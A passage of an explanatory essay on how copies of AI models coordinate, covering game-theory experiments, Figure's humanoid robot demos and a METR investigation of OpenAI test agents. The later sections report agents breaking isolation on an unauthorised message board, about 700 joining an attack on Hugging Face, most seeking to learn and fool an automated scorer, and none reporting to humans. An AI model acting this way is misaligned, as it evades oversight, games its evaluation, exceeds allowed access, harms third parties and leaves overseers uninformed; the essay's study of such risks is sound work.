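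A score of 1 means the copies reached the best joint outcome, and −1 means the worst. Zero means they did only as well as in the game's worst symmetric Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Two of the models were commercial systems, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The other eleven were small open-weight models, which anyone can download. Gemini scored 1 in five of the seven kinds of two-player game. The table shows results for five kinds.

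| Game | What the players need to do | GPT-5.6 Luna | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Both take a risk that pays only if the other takes it too | 0.86 to 1 | Up to 0.7–0.9 |
| Public goods | Both contribute at a private cost | 0.47 to 0.60 | Up to 0.7–0.9 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both give up a private gain | 0.47 to 0.60 | Mostly 0.2 to 0.65 |
| Chicken | Avoid both holding firm | 0.86 to 1 | −0.21 to 0.76, most near 0 |
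| Anti-coordination | Choose different actions | 0.86 to 1 | Several below −0.5 |

Copies that think alike do well when they need to choose the same action, but badly when they need to choose different ones. Several open-weight models did well in coordination games but came close to the worst possible result in anti-coordination games, because both copies picked the same action. Larger models did not do consistently better than smaller ones.

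GPT-5.6 scored surprisingly well in anti-coordination. If two copies choose between two actions, and each picks the first with probability p, they choose differently with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half. A score of 0.86 in a simple two-action game means choosing differently about 93% of the time. Copies with exactly the same information could not do this, so something must have distinguished them. Sinishaw and colleagues say that the copies had no index to break the tie, but the copies were cast as Player 1 and Player 2, which may have been enough to distinguish them.

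Larger groups did worse. When two teams of two or three copies each played against each other, most models scored below zero in several kinds of game. Almost all the scores fell when the number of actions rose from two to three. One of the two best models went from 0.13 to −0.12 in a game where the teams gained by making similar choices. The commercial models did not play the team games because of the cost, so these results may understate what the strongest systems can do.

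The study also doesn't show that sharing weights caused the cooperation. It compares the scores with an equilibrium instead of with scores against other partners, so a model that cooperates with everyone would also score well.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) studied matching choices in more detail. If two players each pick a number from 1 to 100 at random, they match 1% of the time, but people often do better by choosing numbers that stand out, such as 1, 50 or 100. The researchers gave more than 20 models 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When the instructions were to coordinate, the models were competitive with the Amsterdam group but clearly worse than the Nottingham group, whose choices depended more on local culture.

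Models from the same family made matching choices much more often than mixed groups, because their answers varied less. More reasoning did not help, and one model given more time to think often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option on the list. Choosing the first option works for copies that see the same list in the same order, but the researchers had shuffled the options. Copies working in different places would also see different lists, so a shared habit could still lead them to different choices.

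### Whether copies favour one another

Telling a model that it is playing a copy of itself doesn't reliably make it more cooperative. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) describes a repeated public goods game, in which players contribute points to a shared pot. When researchers told models that they were playing against themselves, those instructed to put the common good first contributed less, while those instructed to put themselves first contributed more. Meta's Llama 4 was the exception. The differences were statistically significant but were at most four points.

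These models are old, and newer ones might react differently. But if shared weights alone created loyalty, contributions should have risen under both instructions.

In experiments reported in *The Artificial Self*, models generally preferred coherent identities to incoherent ones, and different models favoured different identities. The models could also pick up expectations about their identity from conversations on seemingly unrelated subjects. Two copies with the same weights but different histories might therefore disagree about whether they belong to one larger self.

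The paper also gives a reason why copies might come to rely on fixed rules. If an AI system refuses a request and explains why, a person can often rewind the conversation and try again, using the explanation against a copy that doesn't remember the first attempt. Following a fixed rule reveals less than giving a new argument each time. Fixed rules would also make it easier for copies to predict one another, which would help them coordinate without messages.

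### Two robots and one bed

Robots that work side by side can see each other, unlike the copies in these games. In Figure's *Helix* demonstration of February 2025, two humanoids running the same set of weights put away groceries together. A person could assign the roles in ordinary language. The Robot Report gives the example of an instruction to hand a bag of cookies to the robot on the right.

Figure's *Helix-02 Bedroom Tidy* shows two humanoids doing a harder task. They tidy a bedroom in under two minutes and make the bed together. Figure says the robots run the same learned network but exchange no messages and have no shared planner or central coordinator. Each robot watches the room through its own cameras and predicts the other's next action from its movements. It may also get information from the pull of the comforter they are both holding.

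The robots' positions distinguish them. Because they stand on opposite sides of the bed, the same network receives different images and produces different movements for each.

This is Figure's own demonstration, and the company doesn't report how often the robots fail. People gave the robots the task, and the robots had learned it from training data, so the result is weak evidence that copies trained for separate jobs would work together without practice. Replacing one robot with a person, or with a robot that runs different software, would show whether the shared network matters. A robot that can read its partner's movements might do almost as well with either partner.

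### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

A much larger group of copies organised itself in July 2026. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on cybersecurity tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them began communicating on an unauthorised message board and sent over 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

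METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the group of agents worked. Two staff from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much text to read that they relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse it. METR warns that this may have made the group look better coordinated than it was.

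Few of the agents that stayed out of the attack seem to have refused. The great majority of agents under test never used the message board, so most of them presumably never knew about the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined, though some may have taken part only briefly.

The other 450 or so board users did not take part. Agents that reached the board during the attack usually joined the attack quickly, so most of the 450 had probably stopped running before it began or arrived after it had died down. METR found one agent that declined because it recognised the activity as malicious. Another kept attacking but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines.

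About 95% of the attackers were copies of one research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and the other 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. But Sol copies made up about 10% of the board users whose records METR received. The difference may be because Sol copies were less willing to join the attack, or because fewer of them were running at the right time.

### Coordinators, vetoes and duplicated work

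The group had coordinators but no single leader. An agent facing a task it considered impossible started the main board by asking for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After about ten hours, an agent arrived with the same task and far more of its computing budget left. The founder sent it a file of notes and handed over its work. The newcomer sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed on parts of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator, but other agents led the attack itself.

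Sharing weights probably made communication easier. Agents often seemed to understand messages that looked far too short to make sense without more context, and METR suggests that similar models working on similar tasks already shared much of that context. Sharing weights may also have led to wasted work. The main coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts", and two agents appear to have independently invented a personal mailbox within about five hours of each other. Nobody used the first, but the second spread.

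The agents also developed rules that let an agent tell others to hold off, veto a plan or claim ownership of a shared resource. When one agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed this as manipulation, and the first obeyed.

But the rules often failed. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object and went ahead when nobody answered in time. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite its instruction to hold. After cases of mistaken identity, at least 19 agents began using digital signatures, which let others check who had written a message. But at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

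A swarm of bees doesn't need such rules because it has only one decision to make. The agents had to divide up dozens of jobs, and on many of them they behaved like a hastily formed organisation whose members sometimes interfered with each other's work.

### What the messages show about shared goals

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to do as intended, and they wanted a passing score anyway. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their records to check how they had reached their answers, so they wanted to learn how it worked and how to fool it. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour found that 97 hoped to learn about the scorer or gain access to it. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group.

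Separate agents could cooperate without caring about one another, because a method that fooled the scorer for one might work for all. The tens of thousands of messages therefore show a common interest, which is much weaker than a goal held by the group as a whole.

The agents' sacrifices are better evidence of a shared goal. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that could help only the others. Many of them already believed they could no longer pass, so they were giving up little. Some needed persuading. One promised to run an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours, and apparently ran it only after another agent pressed it to keep its promise. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment cancelled its own attempt because the attempt might have spoiled its result.

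Some agents set up tests whose results they would never see, and described this in their reasoning as altruistic. METR found little sign of agents trying to benefit from the group's work without contributing. So at least some seem to have cared whether other agents succeeded, though usually less than about their own tasks.

This concern may not come from shared weights. An OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations, and they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. Giving unrelated models the same tasks and board would help separate these causes.

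For people who hope to use some copies to watch others, the agents' failure to alert humans matters more than why they cooperated. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered reporting what was happening, and none of them did. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. This shows that people can't count on copies to volunteer a warning, though a copy assigned to watch for misconduct might behave differently, since these agents had no such instructions.

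### Slow and broken links

The group posted a message every six seconds on average, but that comes to only about 60 per agent over five days. Most of its organisation would still have worked over a slower link. The founder's notes, for example, would have been almost as useful an hour late, and messages stayed on the board after the agents that wrote them had stopped running. Some agents also stored notes there in case a fault reset their memory. A robot industry could share plans and discoveries between distant sites in the same way.

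Delay would disrupt decisions with short deadlines more. Signals between Earth and Mars take at least three minutes each way, so nobody on the other planet could have answered the 40-second call for vetoes in time.

In a small example of lost contact from the same board, the agent responsible for a shared file didn't answer when the file disappeared. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it because the team had agreed that only one agent should write to that place. It looked up what others had done in a similar case, announced a countdown and then restored the file. When the missing agent returned, it thanked the teammate. This worked because every agent could still read the board. Two robots cut off from each other could both decide to take over the same furnace, or both leave it to the other.

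The experiments on silent games suggest that copies with no communication link would do best when they all need to do the same thing, such as shutting down a line when power fails. They would have more trouble dividing new work, especially in large groups. Serial numbers and fallback roles would help, and robots within sight of each other could use their positions, as Figure's pair did. No experiment has tested hundreds of robots that run the same neural network but can't see or contact each other.

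Cutting the links between copies would therefore disrupt new plans more than work they had already divided among themselves. The copies would keep the same goals, so they could resume a common plan once contact returned.
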